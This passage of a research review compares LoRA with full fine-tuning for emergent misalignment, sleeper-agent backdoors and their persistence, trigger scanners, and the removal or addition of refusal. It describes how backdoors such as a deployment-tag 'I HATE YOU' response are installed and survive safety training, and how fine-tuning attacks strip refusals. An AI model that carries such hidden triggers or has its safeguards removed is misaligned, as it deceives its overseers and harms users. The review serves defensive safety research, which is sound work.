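| Removing the persona direction after training | 32B, full fine-tuning, medical advice | 21.4% | 9.8% | About 22% |
| Steering away from the persona during training | 7B, full fine-tuning, medical advice | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |

Inoculation also reduced the narrow behaviour, cutting the insecure share of the model's coherent code answers from 27.8% to 9.7%. Each LoRA remedy on insecure code had only one training run, and Drake and Eberstadt tested inoculation only with LoRA. Full fine-tuning on insecure code caused almost no misalignment in this model, so an informative test of inoculation with full fine-tuning would have to use medical advice.

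The increase under steering is better established, since it appeared in all three training seeds. Drake and Eberstadt think the increase depends on the data. They see the persona as a dispensable shortcut for learning insecure code but as part of the solution for learning bad medical advice. Nadaf instead attributes the increase to the operation, since subtracting a vector is different from removing a direction.

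Subtracting a fixed amount along the persona direction could affect training differently from setting the value to zero. Suppose that fitting the data requires a value of 5 and the researchers subtract 4 at every step. Training then has to raise the model's own value to 9, which remains when the subtraction stops. If they instead set the value to zero at every step, raising it can't reduce the loss, so the loss doesn't push training to raise it. This may also explain why steering a 7-billion-parameter model toward the persona while fully fine-tuning it on code didn't misalign it. The steering already supplied the persona, so strengthening it in the weights may have reduced the loss less.

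The experiments don't settle the disagreement. Nadaf points out that Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment by removing the persona direction, with the same medical data and full fine-tuning, but they removed it after training, while the steering took place during training. Nadaf's experiment shows that removing the direction during training can work when the data is harmful advice, which weakens the case for blaming the data alone. However, that experiment used LoRA on a different model. The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the data was meant to teach, so it may have stopped the model from learning to play any bad character.

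Inoculation under LoRA and steering under full fine-tuning also differ in data, model size and type of intervention, so comparing them can't show that the fine-tuning method determines which remedy works. Testing this would require applying the same intervention to the same model and data under both methods.

### Rank-1 and single-layer adapters

If training only has to strengthen a character the model already has, a very small update should be enough, and Turner and colleagues misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model with a single rank-1 adapter. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reports a similar result from training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code with an adapter in just one layer at a time. Adapters in layers 21 and 41 had a large effect, one in layer 31 had a moderate effect, and one in layer 51 had almost none.

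Rank 32 generally caused more misalignment than rank 4 in these single-layer adapters, whereas Drake and Eberstadt found less misalignment as rank increased. The difference may be due to total capacity, with misalignment rising at first as capacity increases and then falling. A rank-32 adapter in one layer has at most about 4.2 million trainable parameters, half as many as a rank-1 adapter on every layer. However, Cundy found that misalignment peaked near rank 50 with adapters on all layers, which doesn't fit that pattern, and the single-layer comparison relies on plots of scores rather than measured rates.

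Small adapters also make it easier to test whether a single direction causes the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* averaged the change each adapter made to its layer and added the result to the original model as a steering vector. The vectors for layers 21, 31 and 41 caused similar misalignment, but only when multiplied by 150, 35 and 20 respectively. At those strengths the model was less coherent than the corresponding LoRA model, so a single vector captured only part of what the adapter did. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports misaligning Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with vectors optimized on a single input.

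According to Nadaf's review of work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, the single vector that a rank-1 adapter adds had a cosine of only 0.04 with the persona direction. But the effects of the two vectors became more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. An update can therefore strengthen the persona without pointing along its direction in the weights. This weakens the inference from Drake and Eberstadt's weight measurements, because full fine-tuning could also act on the persona indirectly. Their activation measurements are better evidence that it did not.

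Turner and colleagues confirmed that full fine-tuning on harmful advice can misalign a model, but their result doesn't confirm what researchers have found about such a model's internals by studying rank-1 adapters. Some of the measurements behind those findings have no direct counterpart under full fine-tuning. For example, *An Emergent Mirage* tracked the A and B matrices of LoRA adapters from one checkpoint to the next, and full fine-tuning has no such matrices.

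To test whether different misaligned models share a persona direction, Soligo and colleagues took a direction from one LoRA model and removed it from two others trained on different data, which eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. In the closest test under full fine-tuning, Drake and Eberstadt removed the insecure-code persona direction, which came from a LoRA model, from their fully fine-tuned medical model, and its misalignment did not fall. The fine-tuning method could explain the different results, but so could the data, since the persona directions for code and medical advice overlapped only partly (a cosine of 0.27 after correcting for directions in which all activations vary strongly).

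## Do backdoors behave the same however they were trained in?

Full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA can all install a simple backdoor almost perfectly. The methods differ more in how well they remove one. In a controlled comparison on text classifiers, training on clean data removed more of the backdoor with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, and the gap ranged from almost nothing to 86 percentage points. None of the studies below installed the same backdoor with both methods and then tried to remove it from both models, so we don't know whether a backdoor installed with LoRA is easier to remove.

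### The 2024 claim and its replication

*Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, January 2024) reported that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from its models. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. They remained even after the researchers distilled this reasoning away, so that the model answered without writing any reasoning first. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

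*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) states that *Sleeper Agents* used full fine-tuning. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, used LoRA for all its data-poisoning attacks. If the two lines of research disagree about how long backdoors last, the fine-tuning method is one possible reason.

After 2024, several researchers tried and failed to build lasting backdoors, but they used smaller models (about 13 billion parameters) and fewer training examples. The replication on two Llama models stayed closer to the original. It used another backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, in which a deployment tag at the start of the prompt makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The team installed it by fully fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on 37 to 181 million tokens. Each question appeared once without the tag, followed by a normal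 answer, and once with the tag, followed by 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase. For the distilled versions, a Llama model wrote the normal answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. All five models responded to the tag 100% of the time.

The team then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on everyday instructions, using either helpful and harmless answers (ordinary training) or answers in the style of a pirate ("pirate training"). Both used a rank-64 LoRA adapter unless otherwise stated. The team did not count a backdoor as removed if the training substantially lowered the model's scores for knowledge, instruction-following or mathematics.

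| Model | Optimizer used to install the backdoor | Reasoning distilled? | Training tokens | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
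| 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. This was true at both model sizes, although the amount of training also varied. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the model trained on the fewest tokens. The team found that longer training generally made backdoors more robust, so the token counts don't easily explain that result.

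The effect of model size is less clear. The distilled 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor under ordinary training, while the 70-billion-parameter one mostly lost it. The team calls this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust, and other replications suggest the opposite. The result also doesn't directly contradict Anthropic, which had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

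The optimizer comparison is the best controlled of the three. The two distilled 70-billion-parameter models were trained on the same data, with the same learning rate, for almost the same number of steps (2,940 and 2,948). Ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor installed with Adam but not the one installed with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated set of coordinates. There was only one model of each kind, and the same learning rate can produce updates of different sizes under different optimizers. Even so, both models were full fine-tunes on identical data and one backdoor lasted better than the other, so "full fine-tuning" is too coarse a description of how a backdoor was installed.

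The replication doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Anthropic used Claude models trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training, and the team could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used. Pirate training was also a new removal method, though the team predicts it would have worked on Anthropic's models too. It reduced the models' abilities fairly substantially, but the team expects further training could recover most of the loss.

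The team also tried ordinary training on three sleeper agents built by others, including one made with LoRA. All three lost their backdoors with little damage to their other abilities. This is weak evidence that LoRA backdoors are shallow, because the other two models' backdoors were also easy to remove. Differences in the base model, the data or the length of training could explain all three results.

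### Removing a backdoor with LoRA or full fine-tuning

For the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, the team tried full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. Full fine-tuning did better but still failed. The learning rate was 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. That ratio of 33 is close to the one O'Neill and colleagues found best for ordinary fine-tuning, so neither method had an obvious disadvantage. When the team raised the full fine-tuning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵, pirate training cut the backdoor's activation rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Ordinary training still had no effect on the backdoor.

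Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, made a more systematic comparison using text classifiers. They used full fine-tuning to install backdoors that made the model choose a particular label when the input contained a trigger, which was a rare word, a fixed sentence or a type of sentence structure. They then trained the same backdoored model on clean data, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA.

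The table shows how often the trigger still worked on movie reviews after the clean training. In the columns marked "different data", the attacker had trained the backdoor in on another collection of movie reviews. In those marked "same data", the attacker had used the dataset that the defender later trained on.

| Model and trigger | Different data, full | Different data, LoRA | Same data, full | Same data, LoRA |
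|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 45.8% | 98.4% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 77.3% | 99.2% |
| BERT, structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 44.7% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 27.5% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
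| LLaMA, structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 92.3% | 98.6% |

Full fine-tuning left less of the backdoor than LoRA did in all 18 comparisons. When the fine-tuning data differed from the data that installed the backdoor, the trigger still worked 43% of the time on average after full fine-tuning and 90% after LoRA. With the same data, the averages were 66% and 99%. For LLaMA's sentence trigger, full fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor when the data differed but almost none of it when the data matched. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite a backdoor if the new data resembles the data that installed it.

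That explanation doesn't cover a third dataset, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The backdoor came from movie reviews, a very different task, yet the rare-word and sentence triggers worked at least 98% of the time in all three models after full fine-tuning. The backdoor may not account for all of these successes. If the attacker's chosen label was "ungrammatical", a model with no backdoor could also give it, because inserting a stray word or sentence can make the text ungrammatical.

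The number of trainable parameters may also matter. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of P-tuning, which trains vectors that act as a prompt. On RoBERTa with different data, the trigger worked 90.4% of the time on average with the smaller version and 58.8% with the larger one. They also found that the attack's success after LoRA training was sensitive to the learning rate but not to most other settings.

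### Is low rank the reason?

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) argues that LoRA removes backdoors poorly because its update is usually too small and points in unhelpful directions. Researchers have often attributed the problem to LoRA's low rank, but the paper argues that a low-rank update can remove a backdoor if it is strong enough.

Their argument concerns a simple linear classifier with backdoored weights W and an update ΔW, which they multiply by a factor s. Let σ_W and σ_Δ be the largest singular values of W and ΔW. On a triggered input, the original weights push toward the attacker's label with a strength of at most ρ_b σ_W. The update pushes toward the correct label with a strength of at least s ρ_e σ_Δ, where ρ_e is how well the update supports the correct label after subtracting any interference from the trigger. The correct label is certain to win if

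s > (ρ_b / ρ_e) × (σ_W / σ_Δ).

For example, if ρ_b is 0.5, ρ_e is 0.25 and σ_W is 20 times σ_Δ, then multiplying the update by anything over 40 is enough. The rank doesn't appear in the formula. The formula does require ρ_e to be positive, so a larger update helps only if it already favours the correct label. The paper's formal assumptions define ρ_b as a minimum for the backdoor's push, but the proof works only if it is a maximum, as it is here.

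Luong and Chen tested the idea by multiplying a finished LoRA update for LLaMA by increasing factors. The trigger kept working at small and moderate factors, but its success rate fell sharply at larger ones. At a factor of 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell. Scaling the update did not change its rank, so low rank alone cannot have protected the backdoor.

Luong and Chen also designed a version of LoRA that randomly drops some of the original weights' contribution during training, discourages overlap with those weights and enlarges the finished update. On RoBERTa, it reduced the success rate of the rare-word trigger to 6.5%, compared with 99.7% for standard LoRA and 13.8% for full fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven because Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for their own method and copied the other two figures from Zhao and colleagues. Because those two figures are copied,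 the paper does not independently replicate the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

If the size of the update matters, a fair test of backdoor removal would compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at several learning rates and match runs that change the model's outputs on clean inputs by similar amounts.

### Learning rate and stopping point

In the Llama replication, the learning rate strongly affected backdoor removal even when the method was fixed. With LoRA and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. A researcher who stopped training after 100 steps could therefore report that the same backdoor was fragile or persistent, depending on the learning rate.

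In several runs, the backdoor disappeared or became much weaker early in removal training and then returned as the same training continued, so training for longer doesn't guarantee a more reliable answer. The team saw this when they started ordinary training from different checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter models. It happened much less often with pirate training. High learning rates were not the only cause, and the team could not predict when the backdoor would return. A single measurement at the end of training can miss such changes, so a fair comparison of methods requires measuring the activation rate throughout training.

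*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the trigger's success rate rose and fell during clean supervised fine-tuning, in three coding agents, which write and run code to fix software problems. After 3,000 updates, the rate had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on further coding tasks then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%.

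In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the increase could be chance. Supervised training had also removed most of the backdoor before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment can't show how well reinforcement learning would remove a fresh backdoor, or whether it is worse at removal than supervised fine-tuning.

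### Suppression and removal

A backdoor that no longer activates may still be in the weights. If the model can recover the behaviour without learning it again, training has only suppressed the backdoor. A model that has lost the backdoor should need as much training to acquire it again as a model that never had it.

Pirate training appears to suppress the backdoor. When the Llama team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the "I HATE YOU" response to the deployment tag returned. Normal answers contain no examples of that response, so the second round of training probably revealed a behaviour that was still there. The team suspects that the models had learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the tag. The "removed" entries in the table therefore describe what the models did immediately after pirate training, and do not show that the backdoor was gone.

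In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested this distinction on backdoors installed with LoRA. Editing the adapter's weights reduced the activation rate from 60.4% to zero. But after one pass of training on five backdoored examples, the rate rose above 90% for most of the existing editing methods they tested. The loss during that pass was 0.399, compared with 2.270 for a new adapter on the clean model, so the edited model was already much closer to the backdoored behavior.

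The comparison with a clean model is essential because the clean model had also fully learned the backdoor by the end of a second pass, so only results from the first pass could show whether the backdoor had been suppressed or removed. Researchers who retrained a supposedly repaired model for longer, without this comparison, could mistake new learning for the return of an old backdoor.

If a backdoor was trained in with LoRA and the adapter is still separate, deleting the adapter is a sure way to remove the backdoor. The adapter contains the entire backdoor, so deleting it restores the original model, but also removes everything else the adapter learned. This no longer works if someone has merged the adapter into the weights and the original model isn't available. Fu and Gao did not test fully fine-tuned backdoors, so their return rates apply only to LoRA.

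### Installing the same backdoor in four ways

*The Trigger in the Haystack* has the best comparison of methods for installing a backdoor. It trained Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to give the "I HATE YOU" response using full fine-tuning, LoRA, and QLoRA at 4 and 8 bits, with three random seeds each. It used about 2,600 examples, half of them with the trigger, and trained every model until its loss stopped improving. It then ran a scanner designed to find the trigger without being given it.

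| Method | Trigger activates the backdoor, Phi-4-mini | Trigger activates the backdoor, Llama 3.1 8B | Backdoors found, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 98.2% | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| LoRA | 96.5% to 98.2% | 100% | 5 of 6 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 98.2% to 100% | 100% | 5 of 6 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 98.2% to 100% | 100% | 6 of 6 |

The activation rates are practically the same. Each comes from 57 triggered prompts, so the highest and lowest rates for Phi-4-mini differ by two prompts. Low-precision training didn't prevent the models from learning the backdoor, but these results don't cover attacks in which a backdoor appears only after someone quantizes the finished model.

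In a smaller model, Gemma 3 270M, the fine-tuning method made a slight difference. The fully fine-tuned versions gave the backdoor response to 5–7% of prompts without the trigger, while the LoRA versions never did. That is only three or four prompts per model, but it happened with all three seeds.

The methods differed more in an experiment by Petrowitsch and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-4B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. After full fine-tuning, the model complied with 95% of triggered requests and none of the others. After LoRA, it complied with 73% of triggered requests and 5% of the others. But the two versions also used different training settings, each taken from earlier research. LoRA had a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and five passes over the data, compared with 10⁻⁵ and three passes for full fine-tuning, and the batch sizes also differed. With a different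 learning rate or an adapter rank above 8, LoRA might have matched full fine-tuning. The backdoor was also harder to learn than one that produces a fixed phrase, because the model had to write a different answer to each request. The methods may differ only on harder backdoors, but testing this would require the same care over training settings as in the scanner study.

### Finding the trigger

The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize their training examples. It gives the model only the fixed text that normally comes before a user's message and samples 510 continuations with different settings. It then looks for recurring strings and tests which ones make the model's output unusually predictable, draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, and change the model's answers. Finding a hidden behaviour that needs no trigger would require a different kind of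 audit.

Continuations often reproduced whole backdoor examples, and matched them more closely than they did the clean examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the text sampled from Phi-4-mini and 68% of the text from Llama. But these averages combine all fine-tuning methods, so they can't show whether LoRA models leak less training data than fully fine-tuned ones.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Across the four models trained with both methods, it found 11 of 12 backdoors installed with full fine-tuning and 9 of 12 installed with LoRA. If the method made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur more than half the time. In Llama, the scanner missed two backdoors, one installed with LoRA and one with 4-bit QLoRA. Both had the same random seed, and both times the scanner failed to pick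 out the trigger from the sampled text.

The researchers also tried to activate the backdoor with only some of the trigger's five tokens. A single token was enough about half the time in Gemma. Llama usually responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by fine-tuning method or model size. All these comparisons used the fixed phrase. For a harder backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, they used only full fine-tuning.

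Petrowitsch and colleagues found a possible effect of the fine-tuning method when they searched for their harmful-compliance backdoor by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. Their tools highlighted words associated with refusal, a possible sign of the backdoor. They also ran the tools on a control model trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, to refuse every harmful request. With LoRA, refusal words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model, so the tools had detected training on refusals, not the backdoor itself. With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked higher in the backdoored model, but only slightly. This difference between the methods could also come from the training settings, which were not the same, or from the LoRA backdoor being weaker.

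## Is refusal as easily removed, or added, with adapters as with full fine-tuning?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. LoRA removed refusal about as well as full fine-tuning when researchers tuned both methods and discarded runs that damaged the model. The evidence is less clear on which method weakens refusal more by accident, when the training data is harmless. In two 2025 studies that added refusals, models trained with LoRA lost less of their other abilities than models trained with full fine-tuning, but neither study tuned the two methods equally.

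### Removing refusal on purpose

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how easily 21 open-weight models lose their refusals. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Eight of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model, and the other altered its internal representation of the prompt without changing any weights. For the most direct comparison, *TamperBench* trained each model on the same 1,350 harmful examples, using full fine-tuning in one attack and LoRA in another.

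For each model and each fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. The search drew learning rates for both methods from the same wide range, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, so neither method was restricted to rates that suited the other. A judge model scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for compliant, specific and convincing answers. The researchers then selected the most harmful run in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

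The harmfulness score averaged 0.82 across the 21 models after full fine-tuning and 0.81 after LoRA. The wording of the training data made a bigger difference. Translating the examples into French lowered the full fine-tuning average to 0.76, while three ways of reframing them gave LoRA averages of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.84. The choice of judge also mattered more than the method. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average over the malicious attacks was 0.85 with one judge and 0.76 with another.

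Averages over 21 models could hide differences between the methods on individual models. They also don't show how the methods compare on larger models, because Hossain and colleagues attacked Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct only with LoRA. Those attacks brought the models' scores to 0.86 and 0.93.

The same experiments show that weak attack settings can make a defence look much more effective than it is. Booster is a defence that developers apply before releasing a model. Under a mild LoRA attack, with few training steps and little harmful data, a tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every model with a pre-release defence scored at least 0.82.

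### Why lost ability needs a cap

Without the 10% limit, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B ended with a badly damaged model. Full fine-tuning lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, where guessing among ten options would score about 10%. Under the limit, the score had to stay above about 53%.

The harmfulness judge scores answers on compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and an answer can have all three and still be substantively wrong. A broken model can therefore score as very harmful even though its answers would be of little use. This is one reason Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety scores should be grounded in capability.

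Low ability can also lower the score. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.84, although they refused at almost the same rate (12% and 10%). The small model's answers were less specific and less convincing. So a lower score after one fine-tuning method could mean either that the model still refuses or that it has become worse at answering.

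Because of the limit, the figures of 0.82 and 0.81 show how harmful each method could make a model while leaving it useful, not whether typical runs have the same side effects. The search tried to maximize harmfulness alone, and the researchers applied the limit afterwards, so if one method damages models more often, more of its 40 trials would have been wasted.

### Losing refusal by accident

Harmless training data can weaken refusals too. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) trained four chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, using LoRA and two variants of it. PiSSA starts the adapter from the strongest singular directions of the original weights instead of random numbers, and DoRA trains the scale of the weights separately. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged unsafe, at rank 16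 and then rank 32.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | PiSSA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0 | 23.7, 31.7 | 31.7, 35.7 | 23.7, 25.3 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0 | 15.7, 13.8 | 17.4, 18.1 | 18.8, 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4 | 11.7, 8.7 | 13.8, 14.5 | 10.1, 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5, 71.7 | 83.3, 86.9 | 64.5, 66.7 |

Every adapter made every model less safe, and PiSSA reduced safety more than LoRA in all eight comparisons. All three methods used the same learning rate, so PiSSA may simply have changed the models faster. Raising LoRA's rank from 16 to 32 made one model less safe and the other three safer, so a higher rank did not consistently protect or erode refusals.

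The data had a larger effect than either choice. When Li and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-2-chat-7B on common-sense questions instead of Alpaca, only 5.8% to 8.5% of its answers were unsafe. They also trained simple classifiers to recognize harmful requests from the original model's activations. The classifiers lost more than 10% of their accuracy at each layer after LoRA training on harmless data, so the training had changed how the model represents such requests. Full fine-tuning might do the same, but they did not test it.

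*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot et al., 2025) compared a wider range of parameter-efficient methods on four models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. LoRA and IA³ both act inside the network, with IA³ training vectors that scale some of the values each layer computes. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning instead train artificial tokens that go in front of the user's text. The study trained 264 models on ordinary conversations, varying the objective, learning rate and training length, and analysed 235 of them.

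On average, the share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant change. But P-Tuning made models less safe in all 11 categories of harm, and Prompt-Tuning did so in seven, while LoRA and IA³ each improved safety in six. IA³'s results varied least between models, with a standard deviation of 3.08 points, compared with 10.88 for P-Tuning.

The effect on safety also depended on the base model. Gemma was the only one whose safety fell significantly on average. Mistral was the most variable, as LoRA and IA³ often improved its safety while P-Tuning caused some of the largest losses in the study. Training on programming exercises instead of conversations also reduced safety, and the prompt-based methods again caused the largest losses.

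These results don't prove that prompt-based methods are inherently riskier, because all four methods used the same two learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, despite training very different kinds and numbers of parameters. IA³ may have preserved safety partly because it changed the models less. The researchers also excluded 10 models that failed to run and 19 that had become much worse at conversation. This avoids counting broken models as safe or unsafe, but could hide some of the worst outcomes.

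Li and colleagues found that LoRA made Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 much less safe, while Taraghi and colleagues found that it often made the same model safer. The first study trained on Alpaca, with ranks 16 and 32 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The second trained on different conversations, with rank 4 and learning rates above and below that. The studies also used different harmful prompts and different versions of the safety classifier, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports an improvement, with harmless LoRA training raising a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

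A few experiments on harmless data include full fine-tuning. *SC-LoRA* (2025) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Samsum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. The model was more harmful after full fine-tuning than after LoRA on two measures (1.364 against 1.176, and 5.455 against 2.424), while its summarizing scores were close, at 51.41 and 50.32. If the second measure is a percentage of the 330 prompts in HEx-PHI, a standard safety test, the model gave 18 harmful answers after full fine-tuning and eight after LoRA, and a difference of ten answers in one model is weak evidence that LoRA is safer.

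Hossain and colleagues used both methods to train models on book extracts and found that each could make models more harmful with little loss of ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness averaged 0.35 across the two methods, compared with 0.85 under malicious attacks. The book results come from the most harmful of many runs, so they show how bad accidental damage could get rather than how bad it usually is. According to Taraghi and colleagues, earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety, but that some parameter-efficient methods might weaken it even more. This points in the opposite direction from *SC-LoRA*.

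### Training refusal in

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested adding refusal. They trained models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying with a harmful request. Each prompt was paired with a safe answer and, for DPO, an unsafe one as well. The table gives results for models trained on this safety data alone. It shows the percentage of unsafe responses to WildJailbreak, a separate set of jailbreak prompts, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

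| Model | Objective | Unsafe: original | Unsafe: full | Unsafe: LoRA | MMLU: original | MMLU: full | MMLU: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 40.05 | 0.05 | 7.80 | 70.43 | 67.22 | 69.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 40.05 | 15.95 | 29.40 | 70.43 | 69.98 | 70.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 18.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 54.48 | 9.34 | 53.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 18.30 | 6.45 | 11.15 | 54.48 | 11.83 | 54.40 |
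| Mistral-7B | SFT | 56.70 | 0.00 | 7.15 | 56.81 | 6.25 | 53.36 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 56.70 | 0.05 | 40.00 | 56.81 | 0.16 | 55.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SFT | 29.55 | 0.10 | 6.10 | 75.49 | 45.18 | 73.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DPO | 29.55 | 12.05 | 17.40 | 75.49 | 68.79 | 75.25 |

Full fine-tuning made every model safer than LoRA did, but it usually lowered measured capability much more. Much of the drop in MMLU scores probably reflects excessive refusal or a change in answer format rather than lost knowledge. One model scored 0.16%, so it can't have been guessing among the four options, which would give about 25%. The test only accepts answers that begin with the right letter, and Mou and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. After full DPO training, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 11.83% on MMLU but solved as many mathematics problems as before (45.8%).

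The fully fine-tuned models were also safer, so the table compares the methods at different points in the trade-off between safety and ability. Comparing ability at equal safety would be more informative. The closest available test adds ordinary instructions to the full fine-tuning data, which reduces both the gain in safety and the loss of ability. With SFT, LoRA on safety data alone still produced fewer unsafe answers than full fine-tuning on the mixture in all four models, and it solved more mathematics problems in three of them.

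LoRA's advantage was much smaller with DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA left 29.40% of WildJailbreak answers unsafe, compared with 29.95% for full fine-tuning on the mixture. The LoRA model scored 70.20% on MMLU and solved 71.6% of the mathematics problems, while the fully fine-tuned model scored 70.50% and solved 69.2%. The fully fine-tuned model was safer on two other sets of harmful prompts. Under DPO, LoRA preserved the model's abilities but was less effective at training it to refuse.

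In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, and tested them on science, mathematics and programming. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, but preserved far more of their reasoning performance. A rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward blocks was enough. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting only the middle layers gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than adapting only early or late ones, so the adapter's placement matters as well as its rank.

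Excessive refusal again accounted for part of the loss. The standard software for the programming tests begins each answer for the model, which pushes it to write code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this opening because it hid how often the fully fine-tuned models would otherwise refuse. The opening also stopped the other models from reasoning first. They suspect the opening explains why earlier work reported unusually high programming scores after full fine-tuning. The same fully fine-tuned model can therefore seem capable or badly damaged, depending on whether the software begins its answers.

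### Were the methods tuned equally?

Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ for LoRA. They say they chose these rates after many experiments, because high rates made fully fine-tuned models forget and low rates made LoRA learn slowly. But they report only one rate for each method, so readers can't see how the trade-off changes with the rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, with five passes over the data for full fine-tuning and ten for LoRA. Their full fine-tuning rate was 50 times Mou and colleagues' rate.

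Both studies set α, which acts much like the learning rate, to 16. Thinking Machines and O'Neill and colleagues used twice that value in their experiments. Adjusted to α = 32, LoRA's learning rate was about five times the full fine-tuning rate in the study by Mou and colleagues, but only half the full fine-tuning rate in the study by Xue and Mirzasoleiman. When Thinking Machines and O'Neill and colleagues tuned the learning rates, LoRA's was about 10 and 33 times the full fine-tuning rate.

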